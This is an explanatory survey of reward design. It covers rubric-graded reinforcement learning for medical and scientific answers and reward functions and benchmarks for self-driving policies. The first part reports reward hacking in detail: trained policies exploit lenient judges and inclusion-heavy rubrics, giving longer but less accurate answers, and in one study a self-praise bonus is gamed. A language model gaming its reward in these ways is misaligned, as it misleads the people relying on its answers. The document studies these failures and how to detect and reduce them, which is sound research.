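In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether a judge's marks stay accurate while a policy trains on them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 scientific ones. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel's marks were not used in training.

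Every 25 steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated how much of this new credit was wrong:

$$E = \frac{\sum w\, N\, J}{\sum w\, N}$$

The sums cover all the criteria for 300 test questions. $N$ is 1 if the judge credits a criterion that it did not credit 25 steps earlier, $J$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it, and $w$ is its weight.

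| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Wrong share of new credit, medicine | Rises from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Wrong share of new credit, science | Rises from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Random errors probably explain part of these figures, since a chance mistake can look like new progress, and their share would grow as real improvement slowed. But random errors alone would not explain the other results. GPT-4o-mini's scores rose sharply while the panel's improved much less and then levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 29.3 per cent at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end,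 when it reached 31.6 per cent.

Most wrong marks fell into a few types. In about a third of 53,447 cases, a criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer with only one. In the burn example, the judge might accept "hold it under the tap" although the criterion requires 20 minutes. Judges also inferred claims that the answer never made, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many wrong marks as GPT-OSS-120B, but their mix of mistakes was nearly the same.

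*Rubric Dropout* describes a similar decline on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench. The policy's score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training judge climbed to 72 per cent. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, training with an unmodified judge raised a policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. When the researchers added a bonus for self-praise to the judge's score, training instead lowered the policy's HealthBench score to 36.1.

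A panel of three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They sampled answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability of those answers fell when the rubric was removed. This gap narrows as the policy learns to do what the rubric requires without being prompted. Within each run, changes in the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in that score. The gap could therefore show when to stop training, but it can't detect problems that the rubric leaves out.

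### When a correct mark rewards a worse answer

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for that problem by having the three panel models compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's, first with the rubric and then without it. The panel preferred the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B on 85.8 per cent of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent without it.

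The same judges produced nearly opposite results, so inaccurate marking by the training judge can't be the main cause. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower for overall quality.

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. In a sample of 500 questions, 90.2 per cent of the weight went to criteria that an answer can meet by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature. Only 8.6 per cent went to verified correctness or to things an answer should avoid. After training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The answers grew longer and contained more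 factual claims, including more wrong ones.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives an example of an exploitable criterion that credits any answer advising the user to consult a healthcare provider before acting. A policy can meet it by adding that advice to every answer, without judging whether the user needs to see anyone.

In the burn example, suppose an answer meets the three positive criteria and doesn't recommend ice or butter, but runs to three pages and tells the user to burst any blisters. Its correct score is 14/14, because no criterion covers blisters or length. The reward is misspecified, and a better judge would give the same score, so only a change to the rubric can correct it. But if the judge accepts "hold it under the tap" as 20 minutes of cooling, the rubric is sound and a better judge can fix the mistake.

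The results support this distinction. Changing from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-OSS-120B reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 points in science. But quality still fell in both domains, and even in science, judges without a rubric preferred the trained policy on only 37.6 per cent of questions.

Language models also supplied the preferences given without a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with medical and scientific experts only on individual criteria, so experts might not share its overall preferences. But language models tend to favour long answers, so that bias is unlikely to explain the panel's preference for shorter ones. The researchers did not repeat their training runs with different random seeds, and they describe the link between the rubrics' content and the fall in quality as a correlation.

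HealthBench has a milder form of the same imbalance, with 76.1 per cent of its weight on criteria that reward including content. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving on HealthBench even though judges without a rubric preferred the original model. A higher HealthBench score therefore shows that answers contain more of what physicians listed, but not that a physician would prefer them.

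### Using disagreement between judges

Several groups have tried to make the ratings more reliable by using more than one judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the data from *Rubrics as Rewards* separately with each of five judges and got HealthBench scores from 29.6 to 33.9 per cent, compared with 25.7 before training. Training on the average of two judges' ratings gave 30.7, compared with 29.6 and 33.8 for the same two judges alone.

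Leaving out answers on which the judges' ratings differed by more than 30 per cent of the scale's range raised the score from 30.7 to 34.7. This removed about 5 per cent of answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings of 3 and 4 differ by 25 per cent of the range, so the method keeps the answer. Ratings of 2 and 4 differ by 50 per cent, so the method replaces the answer's reward with the group's average. The answer's advantage is then zero, and the policy learns nothing from it.

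With another pair of judges, the researchers also gave more weight to the judge whose rating was more certain. Each rating is a probability-weighted average of the possible scores, and the judge's weight in the combined reward is $1/(1 + \text{variance})$. A judge that puts all its probability on 4 has a variance of 0 and a weight of 1, while one split evenly between 2 and 4 has a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5. Weighting by certainty and removing disagreements together scored 36.4 per cent, against 33.9 for the best single judge. Weighting by certainty alone scored 33.0.

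The size of the benefit is uncertain. On a smaller test, thresholds of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35 gave scores of 30.1, 33.0 and 27.3, compared with 31.4 when the method removed nothing. Raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.35 changed the share of removed answers from 5 to 2 per cent, which seems unlikely to lower the score by nearly six points. Chance differences between training runs may therefore be about as large as the reported gain. The confidence intervals for HealthBench come from resampling test questions and don't capture such differences. On GPQA-Diamond, where the researchers trained five policies for each method, the gain over the best single judge, from 40.6 to 41.2 per cent, was not statistically significant.

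GPT-4o-mini was again both a training judge and the HealthBench grader, but the combined method still came first when a model from another company regraded the answers. Disagreement between judges can reveal only mistakes they don't share, and removing disputed answers loses useful information if one judge has detected a danger that the other missed. Adding judges also can't supply a criterion that the rubric lacks. With GPT-OSS-120B as the only judge, 97 per cent of the trained policy's answers reached a 4,000-character limit, compared with 4.2 per cent before training. In a run with GPT-4o-mini, a length penalty cut the average answer from 3,869 to 1,815 characters, and the score rose slightly.

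### Changing the criteria during training

Another response is to change the rubric during training, so that the policy has less time to exploit any one criterion. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) starts with one criterion and adds another at regular intervals. The newest criterion has half the total weight and the earlier ones share the rest equally, so with five criteria each earlier one has a weight of 1/8. The method needs no stronger judge, because a frozen copy of the original model compares pairs of answers on each criterion. An answer's reward is the weighted share of comparisons it wins.

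For health questions, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B with 13 general criteria based on HealthBench's rubrics, adding one every 50 steps. The model's HealthBench score improved by 14.6 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for their version of *Rubrics as Rewards* and 13.5 per cent when each question had its own rubric. On the part of HealthBench whose criteria several medical professionals had confirmed, the score improved by 25.4 per cent, compared with 7.5 and 10.5 per cent for the other two methods. Adding criteria gradually accounted for most of the improvement, since scoring answers separately instead of in pairs gave almost the same gains. But the training criteria came from the benchmark's own rubrics, so the scores can't show whether both leave out the same things.

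Human readers did confirm an improvement in the researchers' other domain, short fiction. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story 70.5 per cent of the time. The fiction experiments suggest why adding criteria gradually helps. A policy trained on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of its stories peaked at about training step 100.

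The order of the criteria seems less important. On a fiction benchmark, models trained with three random orders won 73.9, 79.6 and 81.0 per cent of comparisons with the original model, and the model trained with the main order won 73.9 per cent. There is little evidence here that training has to move from easy criteria to hard ones.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, use difficulty to calculate the reward instead. They borrow a model from exam design, in which each question has a difficulty and a measure of how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. A small network predicts both numbers for each criterion, and the reward is an estimate of the answer's quality based on which criteria it meets. On average, the trained policy scored 1.7 points higher than one trained with ordinary GRPO, and it scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher on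 hard medical and scientific criteria. The method assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality. The answers from Mahmoud and colleagues' policy became more complete and less accurate at the same time, so a single scale may not describe medical answers well.

*Rubric Dropout* keeps the rubric as written but ignores a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each step. All the answers in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. Late in training, a stronger judge's scores were up to 3 points higher than without dropout on HealthBench-Hard and up to 7 points higher on ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions. But the peak scores of the largest model changed little, from 31.2 to at most 31.5 on HealthBench-Hard and from 67.5 to at most 69.8 on ResearchQA. The method mainly reduces the decline after the peak, so a developer with a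 better judge could achieve much the same by stopping training at the peak.

### What a little expert time can add

Repairing a misspecified rubric requires knowing what it misses. *ARES* (2026) requires its automatic rubric writer to include negative criteria as well as positive ones, and *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair a rubric's defects before training begins. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, the people who write the rubrics read several model answers to a request and restate what the user wants before writing any criteria. If a user asks for help to "improve my Spanish", a rubric writer who considered only the wording might reward a list of beginner's vocabulary, even when the context shows that the user already speaks Spanish.

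In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard tried to build a training reward from about 100 expert judgements. Their policy rewrites a user's question so that a search system finds better documents. Experts graded question-rewrite pairs from 0 to 2 and explained why each rewrite succeeded or failed. The researchers turned these explanations into a rubric with four criteria, which cover whether a rewrite keeps the user's meaning, keeps important names and numbers, is specific, and is well formed. Before training, they checked that a judge using the rubric ranked rewrites as the experts had.

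The final reward combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of the search results. Rewards differed among the eight rewrites in 44 per cent of groups, compared with 6.5 per cent under a right-or-wrong reward, so the policy could learn from far more groups. Measures of whether the search found the right documents improved by up to 6.7 per cent. But the test used general-knowledge questions with known answers, and the automatic part of the reward checked the documents for those answers. The experiment therefore shows that a few expert judgements can add detail to a reward that already has a verifier, but not that they are enough for financial or medical advice, where no such check exists.

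### Rubrics in companies' own research

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Huawei, uses programs for as much of the marking as possible. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, to answer questions about images. If a criterion concerns a number, a date or a position in the image, a language model extracts the value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model can't see the correct value, so it can't copy that value by mistake. A judge marks only the remaining criteria.

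To keep good features from making up for a dangerous mistake, their method also gives zero reward to any answer that fails an essential criterion. In the burn example, making "does not recommend ice or butter" essential would reduce the otherwise complete answer's reward from 0.71 to 0. Across 15 benchmarks, the method averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than training on final answers alone, depending on the training data. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes another study in which combining verifiable and rubric rewards did better than using either alone.

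Huawei's work, like the studies from Scale AI and Vanguard, is a research experiment on an open-weight model, so it doesn't show that the company trains its commercial models on rubrics. Microsoft researchers also worked on *Rubric Curriculum RL*, which used small Qwen and Llama models. DeepSeek's account of R1 describes a released model, but the company used reward models to grade answers to general requests.

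## Writing a reward function for driving

A rubric for medical answers needs a judge to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. In driving, a simulator can measure some criteria, such as whether the car hit something, put a wheel on the pavement or ran a red light. Other criteria require judgement, such as whether the driver yielded at the right moment or gave a cyclist enough room, and good drivers can disagree about them. A reward for driving has to combine both kinds in one number. For years researchers designed these reward functions by hand, and many of them scored a crash higher than staying parked.

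A driving policy receives camera images or a description of its surroundings. It outputs steering and speed commands or a planned path for the next few seconds, called a trajectory. The policy can receive a reward at every time step, often ten times a second. The sum of these rewards over the drive, called the return, replaces the single reward for a finished answer.

### Why one number is hard to write

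Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, trace the difficulty to four features of the task. The first is that many things matter, including progress, travel time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, comfort and effects on people outside the car. They come in different units, and some are hard to define. For example, an obvious measure of progress, the share of the route covered, gives the same score to a taxi service that always stops halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, though most passengers would prefer the second. Safety also doesn't guarantee comfort, because a car that brakes late can frighten its passengers without ever being in danger.

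Passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and residents also want different things from a driving policy, and the right balance may vary by region. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a reward function serves these groups. In practice, a designer trains a policy, watches it drive and adjusts the reward.

Finally, much of a drive's value is clear only at the end, when the car has arrived or failed to. By then the car has taken several thousand actions over several minutes, and it is hard to tell which of them led to the outcome, so designers are tempted to add rewards along the way.

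One proposed solution to the problem of units is to express every part of the reward in money. The US Department of Transportation already prices small reductions in the risk of death, using a "value of statistical life" of $11.6 million in 2020. Knox and colleagues knew of no driving policy trained on such a reward.

### Rewarding habits instead of results

Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications from 2017 to 2020 that used reinforcement learning for driving, to see how researchers had dealt with these difficulties. They developed eight checks that a designer can apply to a reward function. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

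| Check | What the designer looks for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for behaviour that is supposed to help, rather than for results |
| Preference order | Pairs of drives that the reward ranks differently from people |
| Indifference points | A greater tolerance of risk than people would accept |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad habits in the trained policy that the reward encourages |
| Missing attributes | Results that matter but do not affect the reward |
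| Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same result |
| Trial-and-error design | A reward tuned until one algorithm drives well |
| Incomplete description | Unstated details, such as when a drive ends |

Of the 19 publications, 13 used reward shaping, which means adding a reward for behaviour that the designer expects to help. Four of them penalised a car for leaving the centre of its lane, while others penalised lane changes, rewarded overtaking or discouraged any steering away from straight ahead. Such rewards encourage habits that are often good but that a driver sometimes has to break. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over for a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. One of the 13 publications reported that its racing policy did not follow the best path, partly because the reward kept it near the middle of the track. That reward was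 misspecified, since even a perfect measurement of the distance to the centre would not have helped.

Safe ways to shape a reward exist. Ng, Harada and Russell described one in 1999, which assigns each situation $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$ and pays the policy for the change at each step:

$$F(s, s') = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the potential is minus the car's distance from the lane centre in metres, a car that moves out by one metre to pass a cyclist loses 1 point on the way out and regains it on the way back. The total shaping reward depends only on where the drive starts and ends, so if every drive ends at the same potential, shaping cannot change which policy is best. Under an ordinary penalty of 1 point per metre, applied ten times a second, the same car would lose 50 points for spending five seconds beside the cyclist. Of the ten publications that Knox and colleagues studied in detail,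 eight used shaping, but none of those eight separated it from the true reward or guaranteed that it would leave the best policy unchanged.

### When a crash earns more than staying parked

People who can't score a drive can often say which of two drives is better. For the preference-order check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. The returns could be calculated for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the car that crashed a higher return.

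The reward function published with CARLA, an open driving simulator, is one of the seven. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It deducts 0.00002 for a totally wrecked car and 2 for moving completely into the opposite lane. On a one-kilometre route, a car that is wrecked halfway, fully in the opposite lane at 60 km/h, scores 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2, or about 501, while the parked car scores 0. The deduction for wrecking the car equals the reward for two hundredths of a millimetre of progress. The only real deterrent is that the crash ends the drive, so the car misses the points for the remaining 500 metres.

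Two reward functions ranked the crash below the parked car and the parked car below a successful trip. A correct ranking doesn't show how much risk a reward tolerates, so Knox and colleagues also calculated an indifference point. This is the probability of success, $p$, at which driving and staying parked have the same average return:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\, G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\, G_{\text{crash}}$$

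In one of the two, Isele and colleagues trained a policy to cross an intersection, a path of about 20 metres. The policy lost 0.01 points every fifth of a second and 10 points for a collision, and earned 1 point for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes four seconds, or 20 time steps, so it returns 1 − 0.20 = 0.8. A crash halfway returns −0.10 − 10 = −10.1. A car that stays still until the 20-second limit returns −1. The indifference point is then

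$$p = \frac{-1 - (-10.1)}{0.8 - (-10.1)} = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.835$$

At this point the car makes 0.835/0.165, or about 5.06, successful crossings for each crash. Adding the half-crossing before the crash gives 5.56 crossings of 0.02 km, or 0.11 km per collision. Driving therefore gets more reward than staying still as long as the car crashes less than once every 110 metres.

Under the most cautious of the nine reward functions, a crash about once per kilometre was acceptable. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often than that. On the same estimate, the intersection reward would need a collision penalty of roughly 180,000 points instead of 10 to require even the drunk teenagers' crash rate. The distances depend on assumptions about routes and speeds, but the gap is far too large for modest changes in those assumptions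 to close. One of the nine tasks was a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.

Designers had a reason to keep the penalty for crashes low. A policy that has just started to learn crashes often, and a severe penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually until it reaches its true value. They did not test either remedy.

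Trial and error was also the usual way to choose a reward. All eight groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the terms or weights until the policy drove acceptably. This process probably catches the worst loopholes, such as driving in circles to collect points for progress. But it fits the reward to one algorithm and one set of test conditions, and the reward's effect under others is unknown.

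### What later reviews found

Newer work had the same problems. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) report in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that most of the reward functions they examined still added separate terms together, and that nine publications left out comfort. The simplest safety term penalized a low-speed scrape as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. None of the publications adapted its reward to the driving context, although the right speed depends on traffic and weather. Adding terms can also produce absurd decisions. If a stationary obstacle blocks the road, the accumulated penalty for waiting may exceed the penalty for a collision, and the policy then earns more reward by driving into the obstacle.

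Abouelazm and colleagues recommend replacing weights with a rulebook that ranks rules by priority. When two rules conflict, the higher-ranked one takes priority. This avoids deciding how many metres of progress a collision is worth, although someone still has to choose the ranking. Abouelazm and colleagues found no general method for validating a reward function apart from Knox and colleagues' checks, which are hard to do by hand in a field as complex as driving.

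*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) aims to make that work easier by helping the designer find situations where a reward fails. It treats a hand-written reward as evidence about the true reward, valid only for the scenes the designer had in mind. The method estimates which other rewards would have led to equally good driving in those scenes, then proposes a new scene that should reveal the most about which of them is right. The designer then revises the reward. In a simplified task where a car had to merge across traffic, this improved driving in unseen scenes faster than the alternatives. The designer still has to recognise bad driving when the method exposes it.

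### The composite scores of NAVSIM

By 2026, researchers usually trained a driving policy to copy recorded human driving, which is called imitation learning, and then refined it with rewards. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a common reward is a benchmark score, especially the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS).

The score comes from *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark built from recordings of real traffic. The policy sees a scene and plans a trajectory for the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along this trajectory while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. It then calculates

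$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

Each component lies between 0 and 1. $NC$ penalises collisions that are the car's fault, with a smaller penalty for hitting a stationary object. $DAC$, drivable-area compliance, checks that the whole car stays on the road. $EP$ measures progress along the route relative to a safe upper limit that a rule-based planner estimates. $TTC$, time to collision, checks that the car would not soon hit something if it kept its current speed and direction. $C$ measures comfort.

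Unlike the rubric formulas, this one uses multiplication, so one serious failure can cancel everything else. If $NC$ is 0, the whole score is 0, however smooth the ride. The last three components can still compensate for each other. For example, a trajectory with full progress and comfort that comes too close to another car earns (5 + 0 + 2)/12, or 0.58.

PDMS also does poorly on Knox and colleagues' check for risk. A car that stays still in a quiet scene earns nothing for progress but can earn full marks for everything else, for a score of 7/12, or 0.58. A perfect drive scores 1 and a serious crash scores 0, so the indifference point is a 58 per cent chance of a perfect drive. Used as a reward, PDMS would therefore favour driving over staying still even if the car crashed in 40 per cent of such four-second scenes and drove perfectly in the rest. A zero for crashing is not a strong deterrent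 when staying still also scores well below 1. The choice in this calculation is artificial, and the result doesn't show how any trained policy behaves.

The extended version, EPDMS, came with the second version of NAVSIM. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) writes it as

$$\text{EPDMS} = NC \times DAC \times DDC \times TL \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,LK + 2\,C + 2\,EC}{16}$$

$DDC$ penalises driving in the wrong direction, and $TL$ penalises running a red light. $LK$ penalises staying too far from the lane centre for an extended time. Four of Knox and colleagues' 13 shaped rewards also encouraged staying near the lane centre. According to *DriveVLA-M0* (2026), the benchmark switches $LK$ off at intersections, where the marked centre line may be unreliable. $EC$ penalises abrupt changes in acceleration between the plans for successive moments.

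EPDMS makes some allowance for context by comparing the policy with the recorded human driver. According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), the policy gets full marks for a rule if the human also broke it. A car can cross into the opposite lane to pass a parked van without a penalty if the human did too. But the policy also avoids the penalty when the human broke the rule through carelessness. The benchmark's maintainers later corrected how this filter worked, so *DriveFuture* (2026) reports scores from before and after the correction under different names.

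PDMS tests one plan per scene. *S2Planner* (2026) points out that the policy never replans during the four-second simulation, and that other road users don't react to it. Suppose a car is merging into traffic. If it waits for a gap and makes 70 per cent of the reference progress, it scores (3.5 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.875. If it pushes in ahead of another car and stays just outside the time-to-collision limit, it scores 1. A real driver behind might brake in alarm, but the simulated driver carries on as recorded. Yang and colleagues point out more generally that fixed rules often fail to capture whether a lane change is natural or a yield is well timed.

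The second version of NAVSIM partly addresses this by adding a second stage, which uses follow-up scenes generated in advance. The final score is the first-stage score multiplied by a weighted average of the scores in those scenes. Scenes that begin near where the first plan ended count most. If a policy scores 0.9 in the first stage, then 0.8 in a follow-up scene weighted 0.75 and 0.4 in one weighted 0.25, its final score is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. A plan that leaves the car in a difficult position therefore loses points even if its first four seconds were faultless.

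A fuller test is closed loop, meaning that the policy keeps driving and its actions change what happens next. Bench2Drive runs closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator, with 220 routes and traffic that reacts. Its success rate is the share of routes that a policy completes on time without a traffic violation. Three policies in Yang and colleagues' collection of results have scores on both benchmarks, and their ranking differs between the two.

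| Policy | PDMS | Success rate on Bench2Drive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EvaDrive | 94.9 | 40.45 |
| DriveDPO | 90.0 | 30.62 |
| AutoVLA | 89.1 | 57.73 |

Of the three policies, the one that completed the most routes has the lowest PDMS. Three policies are too few to establish how well the measures agree, and the two benchmarks use different sensors and scenes. Policies are also hard to tell apart by PDMS, since 18 of the 21 scores in the collection lie between 89 and 92. Two policies that scored 90.4 and 90.3 on PDMS scored 52.0 and 40.1 on a harder set of scenes with the two-stage test.

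When rewards are built from the same score used for evaluation, as with the PDM score in *FlowR2A* (2026), a gain on the benchmark can't show whether the policy improved on anything the score leaves out. Yang and colleagues warn that a policy may raise a composite score through an easy component without driving better overall, and they recommend reporting the components separately. A policy trained with GRPO also learns little from a routine scene if the reward gives nearly every plan the same high score.

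### Simpler rewards and learned critics

One response to these difficulties is to put less into the reward. *CaRL* (2025), subtitled *Learning Scalable Planning Policies with Simple Rewards*, argues for simple rewards because they scale better. Knox and colleagues' calculations give a separate reason to keep rewards simple. All seven reward functions that favored a crash used shaping, and neither of the two that passed did. The seven also gave the car points for each stretch of driving, so a car that crashed halfway kept about half the points.

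A simple reward can still be misspecified. The intersection reward had only three terms, yet it tolerated a crash every 110 metres. A shorter list of terms also leaves out more of what passengers and other drivers care about, so a simple reward may make training easier without measuring whether the car yields at the right time.

Learning the reward from people's judgements is a more direct way to include such qualities. *DriveCritic* (2025) trains a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to choose between two trajectories for the same scene. On test pairs, its choice matched the human preference 76.0 per cent of the time. EPDMS matched the human preference least often of all the methods compared, which included general models such as GPT-5 and o3 with no training on the task. A simpler classifier trained on human choices beat the general models but not DriveCritic.

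This is direct evidence that people weigh things the rules miss. It is weaker evidence that DriveCritic would make a good reward, because DriveCritic was tested on existing trajectories, and a policy trained against it could move away from them, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments with text. An agreement rate also counts every disagreement equally, whether it concerns a slightly slow lane change or a near miss with a child.

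### Preferring safe trajectories to human-like ones

Imitation learning measures how far a planned trajectory lies from the one a human drove. Two plans can be equally far from the human trajectory even if one brakes hard or clips the kerb and the other doesn't. *DriveDPO* (2025) tries to correct this with pairs of trajectories. It combines similarity to the human trajectory with safety scores from a rule-based simulation, so that the policy learns to reject a plan that resembles the human one but is unsafe.

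The policy learns from these pairs through a form of direct preference optimization (DPO). If $y^w$ is the preferred trajectory and $y^l$ the rejected one, standard DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^w \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w \mid o)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^l \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l \mid o)}\right]\right)$$

Here $o$ is the scene, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before this stage, $\beta$ is the strength of the update, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, the policy equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the term in brackets is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the policy doubles the probability of the safe trajectory and halves that of the unsafe one, the loss falls to 0.22 with $\beta = 1$.

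With comparisons, the designer doesn't have to specify how much better the safe plan is. But because rules supply the safety scores, the pairs don't account for anything the rules miss. The results in the table above fit this concern, since DriveDPO's policy scored a PDMS of 90.0 but completed under a third of the Bench2Drive routes.

### Learning from takeovers

When a person takes control of a self-driving car, the record shows where the policy went wrong and what the person did instead. Takeovers can therefore supply judgements that no designer wrote down as a rule.

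*TakeAD* (2025) uses takeovers in simulation by an expert with information the policy doesn't have. It runs five rounds, collecting 8,596 samples in the first and about 6,000 in each later one. In each round, the policy first learns to imitate the original demonstrations and all the corrections so far, then trains on preferences built from the newest takeovers. Yang and colleagues report that its success rate on Bench2Drive routes was 25.35 per cent before this stage and 40.83 per cent afterwards. This is stronger evidence than a higher PDMS would be because the test is closed-loop, but an expert in a simulator reacts more consistently than a person in a car.

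Drivers may take over from the driving system too late, or when nothing is wrong. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used 11,162 takeover recordings from production vehicles in three Chinese cities. Copying these recordings directly can teach a policy to react as late as the driver did, so they generated 134 candidate trajectories for each moment. These included the policy's own 32 plans, altered versions of those plans, the recorded trajectory, and versions of the recording in which the driver's correction began 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier.

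A learned scorer then ranked the candidates. It learned to favour trajectories close to the human's from ordinary driving, and to lower the score of trajectories that led to a takeover from the six seconds before each one. If another candidate scored clearly higher during those six seconds, the policy was trained to copy that candidate instead of the recorded trajectory. This is supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, but the scorer does much the same job as a reward model.

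Ren and colleagues tested the results in 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeover recordings.

| Training on takeover data | Scenes completed successfully (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the deployed policy) | 70.87 |
| Copying the recorded trajectories | 75.30 |
| Choosing examples by predefined rules | 75.13 |
| Optimising the policy directly against the scorer | 77.34 |
| Copying examples chosen by the scorer | 81.60 |

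The scorer chose better examples than the rules did, which supports the case for learning from people's corrections. Optimising the policy directly against the same scorer gave a smaller gain. Ren and colleagues suggest that the policy's trajectories moved away from those the scorer had learned to score. Replacing fewer recorded trajectories also helped. When the researchers replaced one whenever any candidate scored higher, they changed 78 per cent of the examples instead of 34 per cent, and success fell by about two points.

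The test ran in a closed loop for the car, but the surrounding traffic followed its recorded path. The car succeeded if it produced valid trajectories and avoided contact with vehicles, obstacles and kerbs. A car that yielded too late and forced its way past another driver would still have succeeded if it touched nothing.

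## What reinforcement learning has achieved in driving

A policy that copies human drivers needs no reward function, and recordings of human driving are plentiful. Developers still add reinforcement learning because imitation tends to fail in a particular way once the policy controls the car. The results in simulation are good, and some policies now score higher than recorded human drivers on standard tests. But those tests mostly count the same kinds of events as the rewards, and there is little comparable evidence from real roads.

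### Why copying human drivers is not enough

An imitation policy learns what to do in the situations human drivers encountered, but when it drives, its own actions determine what it sees next. If it steers slightly too far to the right on a bend, the car ends up closer to the kerb than the human drivers were. The policy has few examples of how to get back, so its next plan is likely to be worse. Yang and colleagues describe how a small deviation from the lane centre can grow this way until the car leaves the road.

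A simple model shows how much recovery matters. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. If it recovers at once, it is wrong for $\epsilon T$ of $T$ steps on average. If it never recovers, it is wrong at every step after its first mistake, and the average number of wrong steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^t\right] \approx \frac{\epsilon T^2}{2}$$

where the approximation holds as long as $\epsilon T$ is small. A minute of driving at ten steps a second has 600 steps. With one mistake per thousand steps, the policy that recovers is wrong for 0.6 steps and the one that doesn't is wrong for about 149. Real policies lie somewhere in between. Researchers call this problem compounding error.

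*RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) examined SimLingo, a camera-based policy that learned from an expert's driving in the CARLA simulator. Near-collisions were far more common when SimLingo drove than in its training data, and collisions accounted for about 80 per cent of the Bench2Drive routes it failed. Good drivers seldom have near-collisions, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to recover from one.

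Reinforcement learning is one remedy, because a policy that drives for itself in training gets into these situations and learns from the results. Another is dataset aggregation (DAgger), in which the policy drives and an expert shows what it should have done. Zhong and colleagues used DAgger to raise SimLingo's success rate on Bench2Drive by 6.2 percentage points without any reward. But DAgger needs a good expert, and for about 30 per cent of the moments leading up to a collision, the plan of the rule-based expert used in earlier work would not have prevented it.

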